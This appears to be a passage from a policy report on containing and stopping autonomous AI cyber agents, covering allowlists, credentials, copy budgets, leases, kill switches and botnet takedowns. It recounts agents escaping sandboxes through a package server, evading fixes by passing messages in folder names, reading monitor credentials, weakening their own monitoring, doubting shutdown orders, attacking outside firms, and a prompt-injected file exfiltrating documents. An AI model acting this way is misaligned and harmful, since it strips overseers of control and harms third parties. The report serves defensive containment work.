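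Such a block has to run on equipment that the agent cannot change. For an offensive system, the natural place is a gateway, a computer on the operator's side that carries all of the agent's traffic. But a gateway can't monitor what a foothold does on the target machine. For the limits to hold, the agent has to work through the gateway and leave as little as possible running on the target. This makes the operation slower, easier to trace and more dependent on its network link.

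### Permitted destinations

The most basic limit is a list of permitted destinations. The gateway passes traffic to addresses on the list and drops everything else, a policy called default deny. If Anthropic's exercises had used such a list, Claude could not have reached the real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

A list of permitted destinations fails when one of them allows more than the operator intended. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet, but the agent reached the internet through the package server, which it was allowed to contact. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, its agent for office work, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. An outsider reported a case in which a malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload a user's documents to those servers using the attacker's key.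 Because the servers were on the list, the documents went through to the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that each entry on a list permits everything anyone can do at that address.

Large public sites are especially difficult to handle on an allowlist. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, an overly broad allowlist let Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fetch the answers to a test from GitHub. An agent may have good reason to download tools from GitHub, but the site also hosts the project that AISI's agent attacked.

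A list can also be wrong from the start or go out of date. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its staff normally check a fictional company's name against real ones, but in this case missed a little-known website. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before every run, because people register new names all the time.

Limiting an agent's reach in advance delays the mission, because operators rarely know every relevant address. An agent that finds the target's files at a second hosting company has to wait for a person to approve access. But a firm boundary also saves people from approving trivial steps. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. When Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%.

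### Narrow and short-lived credentials

In Cowork, the user's credentials never enter the virtual machine that runs the agent's code. The machine gets a token, a temporary pass with reduced rights that covers one session. Cancelling the token doesn't affect the user's login. If an agent misuses such a token, the damage is limited to what the token allows before it expires. OpenAI's package server had neither protection, since many sandboxes shared one login and agents obtained tokens that lasted a year.

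But an operator can restrict only the credentials it issues, and agents find others. OpenAI's agents used credentials that Hugging Face's customers had exposed by accident. In the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. Anthropic's fix to Cowork addresses this at the gateway, which now rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that doesn't carry the session's own token.

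That rule would hinder an offensive system, because intruders often move from one machine to the next with passwords they find on the way. As a compromise, the gateway could hold any passwords the agent finds and use them only on machines already on the list. The agent would then lose the use of those passwords whenever the link failed, which a safety engineer would want but a mission planner would dislike.

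### Caps on actions and time

A gateway can also limit how many new addresses a system contacts, either per hour or in total. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that had lost its target scanned about 9,000 other addresses. At ten new addresses an hour, that scan would have taken about 900 hours, or more than five weeks, which is long enough for somebody to notice. A total limit of 50 addresses would have blocked the rest of the scan.

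Capping an agent's total actions also limits how long it can go astray. In Bouke's model, the chance that a run ends in a breach grows with the number of attempts. Irregular similarly found that models usually left its simulations late, often after hundreds of turns. But hard tasks also take many turns. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range lasted more than 15 hours, so a cap tight enough to stop stray agents early would probably stop many successful ones too.

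Numerical caps do little against an action that is harmful the first time. A single malicious package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Caps also fail if they apply to each agent separately, so they have to cover the whole operation. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a cap of ten addresses per agent would have let them contact 7,000.

A fixed end time keeps a system from outlasting its authorisation. It should come before anything the agent depends on shuts down, or the agent may look for a substitute, as the model that scanned 9,000 addresses did. The gateway should enforce the end time by its own clock, since a target's clock may be wrong. Even then, it cannot stop a program that is already running on a stranger's machine. Time may also run out during a change, so the system should not begin one that it has no time to finish or reverse. An end time does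 not help with a fault in the first hour of a long operation, which is the reason for adding short leases.

### Copies

Banning copying keeps the number of machines that need cleaning up close to the number the operator chose. Operators can enforce the ban for the model by keeping its weights on their own servers and limiting how much data can leave them. They have less control over the programs installed as footholds on other machines. The simplest precaution is to install only programs that cannot spread, but an agent that writes software could add that ability, and a gateway might not detect it.

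Some missions would be impossible under this rule. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, says automation is sometimes essential because malicious software may have to work in networks with no outside connection. It also warns that limiting automation may weaken a cyber weapon by reducing its ability to spread. Stuxnet's makers apparently faced this choice and accepted wider spread.

An operator who does allow copying needs to limit the right quantity. Suppose each copy may make three more.

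| Generation | New copies | Total, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 88,573 |

If each copy makes three more, the total after n generations is (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2. A limit per copy therefore does not bound the total, even when every copy obeys it. Lowering the limit to two still allows 2,047 copies after ten generations.

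A cap on generations limits the total number of copies. If copying must end after the second generation, there can never be more than 13. Each copy has to carry its generation number and give the copies it makes a number one higher. If a fault resets that number to zero, the affected copy can start a new family of 13.

The operator could instead keep a central count and approve each new copy. This limits the total exactly, but only while copies can reach the operator. If copies may proceed without an answer, the limit no longer applies once the operator loses control. Requiring explicit approval preserves the limit but prevents the system from spreading inside a disconnected network.

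A shared budget avoids that problem. The operator gives the original 12 permits, each good for one copy. The original uses three permits to make three copies and divides the other nine among them. However the copies share out those permits, the total cannot exceed 13, including the original, and nobody needs a communications link to check. Like the generation number, the budget works only if every copy follows the rule, because no gateway can enforce it on other people's machines.

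These totals are upper limits that assume every attempt to copy succeeds. Actual spread depends on how many new copies each copy produces on average, and it dies out if that number stays below one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows how this average can mislead when a network contains more than one type of system. Suppose a copy on either a laptop or a server produces, on average, 0.6 new copies on machines of its own type and 0.5 on the other type. Testing only laptops would give a figure of 0.6, which implies that the spread will die out. In a mixed network, each copy produces 1.1 others on average, so the spread grows.

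In Matsuoka's example, two classes of AI agent pass on a hidden malicious instruction. Each class has a reproduction number below one by itself, but together they reach 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting what persists on them reduces the number to 0.381, at which one case leads to about 1.6 cases in total, including the first. These figures come from a worked example, not a measurement, but they show that testing a single type of machine cannot establish that a program won't spread.

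### SecODD's operating envelope

All these limits have to fit together, and SecODD, which Kang and colleagues published in October 2026, is a detailed attempt at a framework for combining them. It defines the envelope for an agent that defends a company's network as a subset of A × T × D × P, where the letters stand for assets, times, data sensitivity and permitted responses. Four kinds of asset, four kinds of time window, three levels of data sensitivity and seven responses would give 336 combinations, and the agent could use only those the company had approved.

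The range of actions an agent may take can expand temporarily under conditions set in advance. For example, a serious sign of ransomware, together with fresh evidence that the agent's own software is intact, might allow it to isolate a production server that is normally off limits. The range also narrows when the agent lacks information. If it has no current record of planned network changes, it can only propose actions for a person to approve.

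SecODD has two states between that advisory state and a full halt, and in both the agent acts by itself. In the first, it may take only actions that can be reversed within a set time, such as quarantining one machine for a few minutes. In the second, it may take serious actions that the company has authorised in advance and that a person must review afterwards, such as freezing an account that a critical service uses.

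Four engineering requirements support the envelope:

- **Tamper-evident logs.** The agent's inputs, commands and software versions go to a store that it cannot rewrite. For the most serious uses, Kang and colleagues recommend a channel that carries data in one direction only.
- **Human involvement.** A qualified person must be able to understand an action and override it within a set time. Actions that affect identities, customer-facing systems or policies shared between customers need two approvals.
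- **Rollback plans.** Every reversible action comes with a rehearsed way to undo it, and every serious one with a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until it passes a new test.
- **Controls on the move to a safe state.** The halt must reduce what the agent can do, and it must not open a new route for an attacker.

Under the second requirement, the company measures human oversight by the probability that a qualified person would override the agent in time. It estimates this from records of how quickly staff respond and how often the override channel works. This is a better measure than whether a person was nominally in charge, given how readily Claude Code's users approved its requests.

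The paper's two hypothetical accidents show where an envelope can fail. In the first, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, suspects ransomware and isolates the server, and customers lose a service. The renaming was part of a migration that staff had approved but nobody had added to the envelope. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates anything.

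In the second case, maintenance leaves a clock slightly wrong, so time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and cancels credentials across the whole organisation. Nobody had limited how many accounts it could affect at once, and staff heard about the decision only after it had taken effect. The proposed remedy is to remove the agent's power to cancel credentials and give it milder powers, such as slowing down login attempts.

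Kang and colleagues have not measured the framework in a working security centre, and they say its thresholds need adjusting for each sector. Its design also relies on information that only a network's owner has.

### Envelopes for other people's networks

An offensive system would have to replace most of that information with cautious assumptions.

| Part of the envelope | SecODD's example for a company's own network | Change needed on someone else's network |
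|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines allowed; production logins and customer-facing services forbidden | Forbid any machine whose owner or purpose is unknown |
| Times | Supervised normal hours allowed; maintenance and migrations forbidden | Assume that maintenance may be under way at any time |
| Data | Public and internal data allowed; sensitive personal data and trade secrets forbidden | Cap how much the agent can read or copy, because it learns what data is only by reading it |
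| Actions | Observing, alerting and isolating one machine allowed; cancelling everyone's credentials forbidden | Allow a change only if the operator has tested its reversal on a replica |

Applied strictly, SecODD's rule about missing information would leave an offensive agent proposing actions to a person for nearly the whole operation, because an intruder almost never has the network owner's current schedule of changes. Operators would probably relax the rule for observing systems and keep it for changing them. The conditions for widening the agent's envelope should not rest only on what it finds on the target network, because a defender can plant false evidence there.

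The four requirements also weaken. The operator's log can reliably cover only what passes through the gateway. A replica may differ from the real network in a detail that makes a rollback fail. An order to halt may never arrive. When the link fails, no one can override the agent in time, so any permission granted because a person could step in should lapse at that point.

A gradual start would reduce the harm from getting the envelope wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), advises organisations adopting agents to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding autonomy, privileges and scope. For an offensive system, that would mean starting with penetration tests, where the network's owner has consented and can supply the missing information.

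### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI first tried to repair its boundary and later rebuilt it. On 5 and 6 July it removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the package server and restricted the kinds of request agents could send to the server. Agents got round these repairs within days, for example by passing messages in folder names.

After OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, it imposed much stricter limits. It first blocked all outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes and required every job to run in its own small virtual machine. It later removed the package server from that environment.

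OpenAI's permanent design allows outgoing traffic only to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific tasks. Separate firewalls enforce the same limits as the network gateways, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised job or service from changing its own boundary. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and is using its own models to look for gaps. It designed all this assuming that agents might take over an entire cluster of machines.

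The new service for stored web content is an exception that needs monitoring, because it is still a shared service with a connection to the outside, as the package server was. In May, before the main incident, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. OpenAI has put more controls around the new service, but other research jobs may still fetch live pages through it if OpenAI approves the case.

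AISI already had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges. It now says that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

The companies are also changing the rules for outside testers. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access, handles credentials and sets the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

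### Realism against containment

AISI and Irregular wanted internet access in their tests because human attackers download tools, look up documentation and rent servers. A model tested without a connection may look less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands, and developers could then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Irregular says that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity". Similarly, DGAP says of cyber weapons that no cyber range can show how a real adversary will react to an intrusion.

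Critics thought the risk should have been obvious. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing. Because the models' cyber filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports similar criticism, particularly because the Hugging Face incident was already public. But it credits AISI with releasing some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

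According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but testing a model before release takes thousands of simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a programme of 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one incident, and a reviewer who read 100 of the transcripts at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Checking a sample afterwards therefore can't replace limiting what the system can reach before it starts.

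Internet access can also make a test less accurate. If a model finds the answers online, as Kimi K3 did, its score may overstate its ability to solve the problem itself. Closed tests may understate what a model can do, but allowing internet access does not always make a test more realistic.

Testers can provide much of what they want from the internet without connecting agents to it. They could store tools on a server that has no route to the outside, so that agents don't need to download them. This would not reproduce everything, such as a live service that changes its behaviour during an attack. If a test needs such a service, its owner could agree to take part, and the gateway could allow connections only to that service.

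Irregular currently tests AI models without any internet access. Semafor reports that Irregular cut off access after models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic compromised outside organisations during its tests. Irregular still plans to publish a white paper on how much access such tests should allow.

The case for open access is weaker when the offensive system being tested will work behind a gateway. A developer measuring the worst a criminal could do with a model has to assume an attacker with no limits, but an operator needs to know how the agent behaves under the limits it will actually have, including when it finds that it can finish the task only by exceeding them.

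## How can a system be stopped in time, even if the link is lost?

Destination lists and caps limit where a stray agent can go, but something still has to stop it within the time budget. A stop succeeds only if:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time from fault to serious harm

Even a very fast off switch will not stop a system in time if nobody notices the fault for a week, or if the person who notices it decides to wait.

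### The time budget in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI published a timeline detailed enough to check against this rule. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, its agents got back onto the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76.5 hours later. The alert that started OpenAI's response came at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping runs at 17:37, about 281.5 hours after the agents got back online and nearly four times the 76.5 hours available. Even an instant stop at the moment of the alert would have come more than eight days too late.

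The 76.5-hour figure is generous. Agents were already running their own commands in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, so the budget for that customer was about 32 hours. An operator must decide what counts as serious harm before calculating a budget, and the owners of the affected machines would probably choose an earlier moment than the operator.

Detection took up about 276 of the 281.5 hours, but a lack of alarms was only part of OpenAI's problem. The alert of 27 June came 11 days before this period began, and the on-call staff advised against stopping the run.

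The last 5 hours and 34 minutes mattered to OpenAI, though they made no difference to the data already taken from Hugging Face. Within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert, agents had read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own store, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. One agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs.

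Stopping a system quickly also requires a complete list of what is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down everything using that family of research models, but they then found one more version with light traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

AISI ended every run within an hour of its alert, but its agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. Stopping them at the moment of the alert would have shortened that period by little more than 1%. The alert was fortunate, since AISI's general monitoring detected an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

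Anthropic had the least time to act. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, so a stop had to work within minutes to be useful.

### Enforced stops

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* counts an agent as stopped only when it can no longer access systems and is doing nothing. An operator can enforce this by removing three things, though each removal leaves a gap.

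| What the operator removes | What stops | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | All traffic through the gateway | Programs already running on other people's machines |
| Credentials | Use of accounts and keys the operator controls | Use of passwords the agent found elsewhere |
| Computing power | The model | Scheduled jobs and programs the agent started on other machines |

It makes sense to remove all three, starting with the network. That protects outsiders first and leaves the agent's working memory intact for investigators.

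Cancelling credentials can be fast. In *Optional Traps* (2026), researchers left a bait credential for a group of attacking agents and set the gateway to cut off any agent that used it. Three agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving the bait. The cut-off was immediate, so nearly all of that time passed before the agents tried the credential. The gateway then refused 58 further requests from them, while the other agents kept their access. Three agents are a small sample, and the researchers say budget limits and the agents' own ability decided as many outcomes as the defence.

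An agent may also have passed work to sub-agents with their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that cancelling one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent can trigger more activity, for example if another agent has instructions to take over when the first stops responding. A shutdown therefore has to cover supporting agents, scheduled actions and independent programs, and if the records of these are incomplete, it may have to interrupt unrelated work too. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board at OpenAI, too many to track down by hand. OpenAI is building tools that halt runs by type of workload, agent or task.

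The agent must not have access to any of these controls. By the afternoon of 19 July, OpenAI's agents held credentials for the tool monitoring them. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a hardware design from the chip maker NVIDIA that monitors agents from a separate system, so an agent that took over its own machine would not control the monitoring. NVIDIA says the design can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds.

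Stop functions inside the harness can fail even when the agent isn't attacking them. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause an action until a person approves it. In all five, if the agent had started two actions together, pausing one didn't stop the other, which could do damage before a person clicked "reject". Some actions also took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

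When Khan ran real models on one of these frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more ordinary customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. A separate gate outside the framework blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. The gate works only if every action must pass through it, which is another reason to route an offensive system's actions through a single gateway.

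Companies can now buy tools that force an AI agent to stop. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objected that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and the 2026 timelines support this objection.

### Watchdogs, dead man's switches and leases

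A stop order can't reach a system if the link is down. Engineers have long used devices that stop a machine when a signal fails to arrive.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that runs separately from the program it monitors. The program resets the countdown every few seconds. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer restarts the machine or cuts its power. The timer would not stop an agent that was attacking the wrong company, because the agent would still be running and resetting the countdown.

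A dead man's switch monitors the person instead. A train driver holds down a pedal, and if the driver collapses, the pedal rises and the brakes go on. A driver can defeat it by putting something heavy on the pedal, so some trains also require the driver to respond to a signal from time to time.

A lease applies the same idea to permission. For an offensive system whose model runs on the operator's servers, it could work like this:

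1. A renewal service, which the agent cannot access, sends the gateway a signed permission that lasts ten minutes.
2. The gateway starts a countdown on its own clock and lets the agent's traffic through.
3. Every two minutes, the service checks that the log is working, that no serious alarm is open and that the person on call has recently confirmed being there. If so, it sends a renewal, which sets the countdown back to ten minutes.
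4. If a check fails or the message gets lost, the countdown continues.
5. At zero, the gateway blocks the agent's traffic, and separate controls cancel its credentials and cut its computing power.
6. If the link comes back, the system stays off until a person authorises a restart.

Without the checks in step 3, the lease would be a weighted pedal. A script could renew it for days with nobody watching.

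A lease stops the system after the link breaks because renewals no longer arrive, whereas an ordinary stop order could not reach the system, which would keep running. To continue after the lease expires, an agent would have to forge a renewal or break the gateway.

But a lease does little when the link works and the staff misjudge the situation. OpenAI's staff would probably have renewed a lease on 27 June. A lease also has no effect on a program left on someone else's machine unless that program has its own.

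### How long a lease should last

The ten-minute lease above allows five chances to renew. If each attempt fails with probability 0.05, independently of the others, all five fail with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. A 15-hour operation would include 450 attempts, of which about 428 would succeed, each starting a new ten-minute countdown. The chance that any of these countdowns would run out and stop the operation by accident is about 1 in 7,500.

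Failures on a network are rarely independent, because one broken cable or crashed server can block all five attempts. Suppose the link goes down for more than ten minutes after one renewal in 1,000. An accidental stop is then about 3,200 times as likely as in the first calculation, and more than a third of 15-hour operations would have at least one. A second route for renewals helps only if it doesn't share a cable, power supply or login service with the first.

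A longer lease would survive more outages but use up more of the time budget. If the link fails just after a renewal, the system runs without supervision for the full ten minutes of the lease. Cutting the lease to four minutes, with two chances to renew, would shorten that period but raise the accidental expiry rate to 1 in 400, even if renewal attempts fail independently.

A ten-minute lease would have been short enough to interrupt most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says its agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. But no practical lease is short enough to stop an action that can do harm after a single step, such as publishing a malicious package. The gateway has to block such actions until a person approves them.

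### Who may stop the system

An off switch also needs someone who is allowed and willing to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) begins with an escalator, which anyone may stop by pressing a marked button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

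Perez also had two AI models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop was possible but absent, those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff had those means in June but did not use them.

Since the incident, OpenAI staff no longer need proof of danger before they stop an activity. OpenAI's monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. The people paged may end the run, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers.

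If this rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, the pause would have come by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the company's secrets. The rule would be too slow for something like the Mythos 5 package, because half an hour to notify staff and half an hour to decide would use up the whole time the package was online.

An incident on 20 September showed that the new arrangements did not yet work reliably. According to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a model in training contacted an outside service at 09:50. A top-level alert followed at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34, about two hours past the 30-minute limit. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) adds that the system did not stop the run automatically as expected, and that it was unclear whether staff should stop it by hand.

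Detection took only 12 minutes this time, so almost all of the delay came from deciding whether to stop the run and then stopping it. A backup that ends a run only if nobody answers the alert would not have helped, because somebody answered within three minutes. It would be safer for the alert to start a countdown that ends the run unless someone records a decision to continue.

The rule also depends on how staff or software rate an alert. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports two cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring. Neither case received the top rating or led to an automatic stop.

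### False alarms

A rule that stops a system whenever there is doubt will often stop it when nothing is wrong. Suppose incidents occur in 1 in 10,000 runs, the upper limit that Irregular reported, and a monitor catches every incident but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In 10,000 runs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. If each false alarm took half an hour to clear, staff would spend about 50 hours on them.

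For a laboratory, that is a small burden compared with what OpenAI and Hugging Face had to rebuild. The greater danger is that people who have dismissed 100 alarms will dismiss the next one too. Users may also look for ways around a stop that keeps interrupting their work, as the security company Check Point warns in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*.

Check Point would stop a captured agent at once, but prefers to steer one that is merely overeager by blocking the dangerous action and suggesting a safe alternative. In its own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished nearly as many tasks as with no security mechanism. Check Point has a commercial interest in these results, and it ran the tests in a research setting. Steering also assumes that the monitor can recognise each dangerous action, which is least likely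 when a capable agent has found a new route.

Another option is to let the system continue only with a person's approval. Wettstein (2025), in *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, built three sets of controls for a simulated cyber system. In one, a person approves actions; in another, the person supervises and can step in; and in the third, the system acts alone. An unresolved alarm could move a system from supervision to approval, so a false alarm would only slow it down. If the link is down, however, no approval can arrive and the system effectively halts.

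### Forged orders

An opponent may send a false order to stop, and an agent that knows this has reason to doubt a real one. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether agents obey shutdown requests, gives agents a way to check each request's digital signature. Some agents that did not comply said they doubted the request's authority.

A signature lets the agent check that a message is genuine, but a cooperative stop still depends on the agent to act on the result. For an enforced stop, the gateway should check the signature. It should also reject any renewal it has seen before, because an opponent could record a genuine one and replay it to keep the system running.

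When halting is safe, a false renewal is more dangerous than a false stop. A forged stop delays the operator, while a forged renewal can keep a stray system attacking strangers. Operators should therefore require more proof to continue or restart than to stop. Any person on call, or any one of several independent monitors, could be allowed to stop the system, while a restart could require two people. However, if the system is partway through a change that is dangerous to abandon, the gateway should first allow the short, tested step that completes or reverses it.

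A defender can also end an operation that runs on a lease by blocking renewals for ten minutes, without forging anything. Mission planners will see this as a weakness, but it is hard to remove without also removing the protection against a lost link.

### Operations without a link

Some targets, such as the plant that Stuxnet attacked, have no outside connection. A system working there cannot receive lease renewals, and its model would have to run inside the target's network, where the operator could not use a gateway or power switch to stop it. The operator could load a single lease that covers the whole job, but the countdown would then run on a machine that the agent might control.

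Such a lease can also be too long, even at 12 hours. OpenAI's agents made most of their progress from one compromised program to several clusters in about that time. A narrower scope would help, such as one that lets the system observe but not copy itself or change anything, but nothing outside the agent would enforce that limit.

If the longest safe lease is shorter than the job, the operator can give the job to an automatic program with fixed steps. The program's builder can at least list in advance what it will do after the link fails, and leave out any step that would be unacceptable without supervision. If the job needs an agent that plans as it goes, the job falls outside any operating envelope the operator can enforce.

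## Can outsiders stop a system its operator no longer controls?

Outsiders may be able to stop a system after its operator loses control of it. Police, security researchers and private companies have stopped malicious programs that belonged to somebody else. Many of those programs formed botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled through a server run by criminals or spies.

### Four programs that outsiders stopped

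WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Europol's early estimate was 200,000 victims in 150 countries. On each new machine, the worm first tried to contact an unregistered web address and quit if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address that day and registered it for about $11, intending only to track the infections. New copies then began to shut themselves down. Hutchins needed no court order, because anyone may register an unused name.

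The purchase came too late for machines whose files WannaCry had already encrypted, and versions without the check appeared within days. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at more than $14 billion. If the usual $10 billion figure for NotPetya is right, WannaCry caused about $4 billion of that.

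Coreflood recorded what people typed on infected PCs so that thieves could empty their bank accounts. By April 2011 it had been running for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. US authorities seized five of its servers and 29 domain names, but that alone would not have stopped Coreflood because it went on collecting data when its servers did not reply, according to *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. A federal court in Connecticut therefore issued a temporary restraining order that let the government run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted these servers, they sent a command that stopped the program.

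The stop was temporary and left Coreflood on the machines, but it gained time. The program could no longer update itself to evade antivirus software, and the FBI and internet providers warned owners, who could opt out of the stop. By the time the court extended the order, the US part of the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*. One hospital network had Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program was no longer running, staff could focus on repairs rather than rush to prevent further losses.

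Emotet's operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021 police from several countries took over its servers. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* counts about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, and infected computers downloaded it through Emotet's own update system. The file cut the computers off from the criminals. It also contained an uninstaller set to run at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, delayed the removal to collect evidence and identify the computers' owners.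 Emotet returned in November 2021 with new servers and infections.

The BKA relied on its powers to secure evidence in criminal cases, and German critics argued that it had exceeded them. In June 2026 the German government sent parliament a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), that would give such operations a clearer legal basis. The bill would let federal police ban the operation of a dangerous system, redirect its traffic, and delete or alter attack data on it. They would normally need a court order to enter private systems in ways that expose personal data without consent.

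PlugX is spying software, and the US government attributes one version to a Chinese state-backed group. That version spread on USB drives and received commands from a single internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7 and found that infected machines at 90,000 to 100,000 addresses were contacting it every day, according to The Record. Sekoia also found that PlugX had a built-in self-delete command.

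French police led an international clean-up using that command. The FBI first tested the command for side effects, then used it under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, published in January 2025, reports that this removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* notes that at least 45,000 US addresses had been in contact with the server. One computer can use many addresses over time, so comparing these figures doesn't show how many infected computers the FBI missed. Some infections probably survived, because the command could clean a USB drive only if it was plugged in at the time.

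### What made the stops possible

| Program | What outsiders took over | Legal basis | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | An unregistered web address | None needed | Scrambled files, and later versions without the check |
| Coreflood | The servers and names that gave orders | US civil restraining order | The halted program, until owners removed it |
| Emotet | The servers that supplied updates | Criminal investigations in several countries | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
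| PlugX | The single address that gave orders | Nine warrants for the US part | Infected USB drives and machines that the command did not reach |

Every copy of these programs depended on something outsiders could take over, and accepted instructions from whoever controlled it. Criminals have since made this harder. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that many newer botnets, unlike Coreflood, check that commands come from their operators.

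A second command channel also helps a botnet survive. In October 2020 Microsoft announced a takedown of the servers behind another botnet, TrickBot. According to the security company Arete, its operators were running it again in about four weeks, partly because infected machines could fall back on a naming system that police cannot seize.

An AI agent can change its addresses and methods while it operates, so outsiders may find no fixed channel to take over. But the agent still needs a model that somebody has to run.

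### Cutting off the model

If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can stop the agent by closing the account it uses. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the September 2025 campaign in which an agent built on Claude attacked several networks, but the response took about ten days. OpenAI's agents took only a little over three days to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's confidential data.

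Governments can also force a provider to act. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The order shows that a government can cut off everyone's access to a model at once, even when nobody knows which account is causing the harm. This is a blunt way to stop one agent, because it also takes the model away from defenders using it to investigate the attack. The agent's footholds would stay in place, and its harness might switch to another company's model.

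No provider can cut off a model that runs on the operator's own hardware or on stolen computing power, so outsiders first have to find the machines. A cloud company can suspend a server it rents out, but a server in the operator's own building may be in a country whose police won't help.

The search is much harder if the system has copied itself. Dubber and Lazar argue that once a military agent has spread copies across the world, cutting one link or seizing one machine will not stop it, and defenders have to find every copy. If they remove 999 of 1,000 copies and the number then doubles every day, there will be more than 1,000 again in ten days.

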